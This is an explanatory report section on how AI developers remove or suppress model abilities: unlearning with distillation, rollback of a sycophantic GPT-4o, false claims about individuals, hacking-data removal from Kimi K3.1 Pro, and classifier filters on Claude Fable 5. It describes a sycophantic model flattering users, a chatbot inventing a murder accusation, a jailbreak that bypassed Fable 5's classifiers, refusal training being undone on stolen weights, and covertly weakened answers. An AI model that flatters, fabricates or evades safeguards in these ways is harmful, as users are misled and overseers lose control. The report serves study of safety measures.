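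In practice, no developer has a perfect teacher that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the suppressed model into a fresh one. The student learned from the teacher's outputs and did not pick up most of the ability still hidden in the teacher. Results were worse when the initial unlearning had damaged other skills or suppressed the unwanted ability poorly.

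Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before distillation. If $\theta$ are its weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the student keeps all the old weights, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

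On a more realistic test, UNDO made it harder for Gemma-2-2B to relearn dangerous biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. UNDO's trade-off between removing knowledge and keeping general ability was no better than that of other methods on this test. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step before distillation at little extra cost.

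### How training produces the overlap

The experiment with two students shows that models with the same outputs can differ greatly in how well an ability has been removed from their weights. The usual training loss depends only on outputs, so it doesn't steer gradient descent toward weights that would be easy to edit later. Ghosal and colleagues' model matched an ordinary one on general tests, which suggests that well-separated weights with a similar loss exist, at least at that size.

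Ghosal and colleagues explain how a small change in training can lead to such weights. Suppose a fact appears in only one article. The neurons active for every article receive the gradient for that fact, but updates from other articles keep disturbing what they learn. The article's sinks meet far less interference, so they learn the fact first. The loss on the fact is then low, so its gradient almost vanishes and does little to make the shared neurons store it. In an ordinary network no neurons are protected this way, so the fact ends up spread across weights that the network uses for everything else.

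Entanglement is therefore partly a product of how training optimises, so the two explanations are not fully separate. Shared weights can be the immediate reason that a later repair does harm, but the weights overlap because training lowered the loss by whatever route was easiest. These experiments remove knowledge or prevent behaviour, and none involves searching for a small edit that improves a finished model. They therefore do not test the main claim of the optimisation explanation, that training has already found the small changes that would make a model more able.

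GRAM comes closest to testing local gains. Gradually switching on one subject's module restored the model's ability in that subject to the level reached by ordinary training and left its general performance unchanged, so a local change can add an ability without harming others. But each module in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, trained on about 40 million tokens on its subject. Someone editing a finished model by hand would have neither the reserved weights nor the information from that text.

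## How deployed models are corrected in practice

In the best-documented cases, companies have corrected deployed models without making a targeted edit to the weights. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of ChatGPT's model with the previous one, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, left hacking material out of a model's later training. Both measures changed the weights that users relied on. OpenAI also offered to block a person's name when the model got facts about that person wrong, and Anthropic put filters around a model that kept its dangerous skills. These measures left the weights unchanged.

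These cases involve real users and real costs, which most experiments lack. But companies choose what to disclose, and they rarely try a second remedy for comparison. OpenAI's decision to replace a model, for example, doesn't show whether an edit would have worked. Moonshot's case is more informative because the company also trained a version with the hacking material left in.

### Restoring an earlier version

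On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. This left the model's weights unchanged. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which meant replacing all the weights with an older set and took about 24 hours.

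The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

On this account, the rewards were at fault, and training produced the behaviour they encouraged. The optimisation explanation allows for a repair here, because OpenAI had rewarded behaviour that differed from what it wanted. The episode is poor evidence of entanglement, since changes to the rewards can work against each other whether or not they affect the same weights.

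OpenAI doesn't discuss a targeted edit in its two accounts, but they suggest why one would have been risky. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its other behaviour tests and a trial with a small group of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Anyone who edited the weights that Sunday would have had no established way to check that the sycophancy was gone. Restoring the old version required no such test, because people had been using it until a few days earlier.

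A rollback also discards whatever the update had improved, and it cannot make a model better than it was before the update. OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to follow the rollback with changes to its training methods and system prompts.

### Blocking false statements about people

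A rollback does not help if the earlier versions have the same fault, as they may when a model gets facts about a private person wrong. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI had not met the person's request to correct or delete it. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the complaint, OpenAI replied that it could block answers to certain requests, such as those containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about that person. Noyb took this as an open admission that OpenAI could not correct false statements about individuals.

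By the usual tests for model edits, blocking all output about a person is reliable but has very poor locality, because it suppresses every true statement about the person along with the false one. A wrong date of birth seems like an ideal case for model editing, since single factual edits usually pass these tests.

A company with hundreds of millions of users might receive thousands of correction requests, and the damage from edits accumulates. The old answer can also return after an edit, and if the person it describes has a legal right to accurate data, each recurrence could be a new violation.

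The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and, as Fortune (2025) reported, his home town.

Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that the model generates such falsehoods itself rather than reproducing errors in its training data. An editor may therefore find no stored false fact to correct, and removing the influence of every document about Holmen could leave the model with even less information about him. An editor would have to insert a true answer or a refusal, then test it with many wordings, since another prompt might lead the model to accuse him of a different crime.

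OpenAI later updated its model to correct the story, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, but noyb still accused the company of breaking the GDPR, the EU data protection law that requires personal data to be accurate. Such an update need not change the model's weights, because a chatbot could also stop repeating a false claim if it searched the web for the person before answering.

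Noyb filed the Holmen complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Jansen reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it by October 2026. The legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data comes before the technical one. Jansen thinks the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

European authorities have also disagreed about whether a correction must change the model's weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model does not itself store personal data. On that view, people's rights to correction and erasure apply to a system's inputs and outputs, and a reliable filter could be enough.

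The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious in a December 2024 opinion. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a developer processed the data unlawfully, an authority may even order it to delete the dataset or the model. On this view, it matters more whether a correction would pass a relearning test.

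### Leaving hacking material out of training

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't roll them back or filter what people do with them. Moonshot AI therefore tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights in November 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, including much more reinforcement learning.

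As that training grew, Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It succeeded if it made the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and a competing open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut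 its hacking skills*).

Removing the security data left most of the skill intact by three measures. With that data, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing it prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The effect looks somewhat larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

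One reason is that the data was removed late, when Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Leaving data out of later training does not erase what a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents relevant to biological weapons from the start of training, which produced much more durable ignorance of the subject.

The other likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does in unusual cases and correcting a program until it runs. A model that gets better at these things will probably get better at hacking, even if it sees no examples of it. Here the tasks themselves overlap, so confining hacking examples to separate weights would not remove the skill either.

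Moonshot's comparison is the closest to a controlled experiment in these cases, but the company designed and ran the test itself. Measuring any loss of ability from the removal would also require comparing the two versions on ordinary programming.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, although neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had aimed only to avoid advancing what AI can do in cyberattacks, and said its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the result fits that aim fairly well. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, whereas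 anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Filtering requests to an unchanged model

Because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, it could keep one model's hacking skills out of general use without removing them. In June 2026, it released the same underlying model as Mythos 5 for selected security organisations and as Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation.

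This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the others, Anthropic describes Fable 5's performance as effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Unlike unlearning, a filter cannot affect the answer to a request it lets through. Its side effects are false alarms. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and at launch they sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including many harmless ones.

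Some of these skills would be hard to remove selectively because they have both good and bad uses. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. If Anthropic had removed it from the weights, medical researchers would have lost it too. With a filter, the company can lift the restriction for researchers it approves.

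A developer can also correct a filter without risking the model's other abilities. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

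The bypass was less serious than the response might suggest. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Outside researchers seeking rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours testing before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic accepts that preventing them all is probably impossible.

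Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, which changes the weights. But this training does not remove the skills themselves, so anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and try to undo the refusals with further training. Suppression can therefore be enough for a closed model only if the company keeps the weights secure. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the next version in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes that version as one model in two forms with different safeguards.

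### Hidden limits inside Claude Fable 5

Another of Fable 5's original safeguards came closer to model editing. It was meant to make the model less effective on requests about developing advanced AI systems, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model. Anthropic's original description, quoted by Willison (2026), listed methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Of these, only parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, changes the weights.

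Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The description does not specify which methods were in use or how much they weakened the answers. The limits were meant to suppress an ability for certain requests while leaving it fully available for everything else, so they were closer to switchable suppression than to unlearning.

Users would not have known when the capability limits on Claude Fable 5 applied. Many researchers objected that they could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic replaced its description of the safeguard on 11 June, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

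When a visible filter blocks a harmless request by mistake, the user can see that and complain. If a hidden change affects requests it wasn't meant to, the user sees only a poor answer, and the developer may never hear of it. The standard tests of an edit do not measure this problem. Outsiders learned of these hidden limits from one paragraph in a 319-page document, so other companies could be making similar changes without anyone outside knowing.
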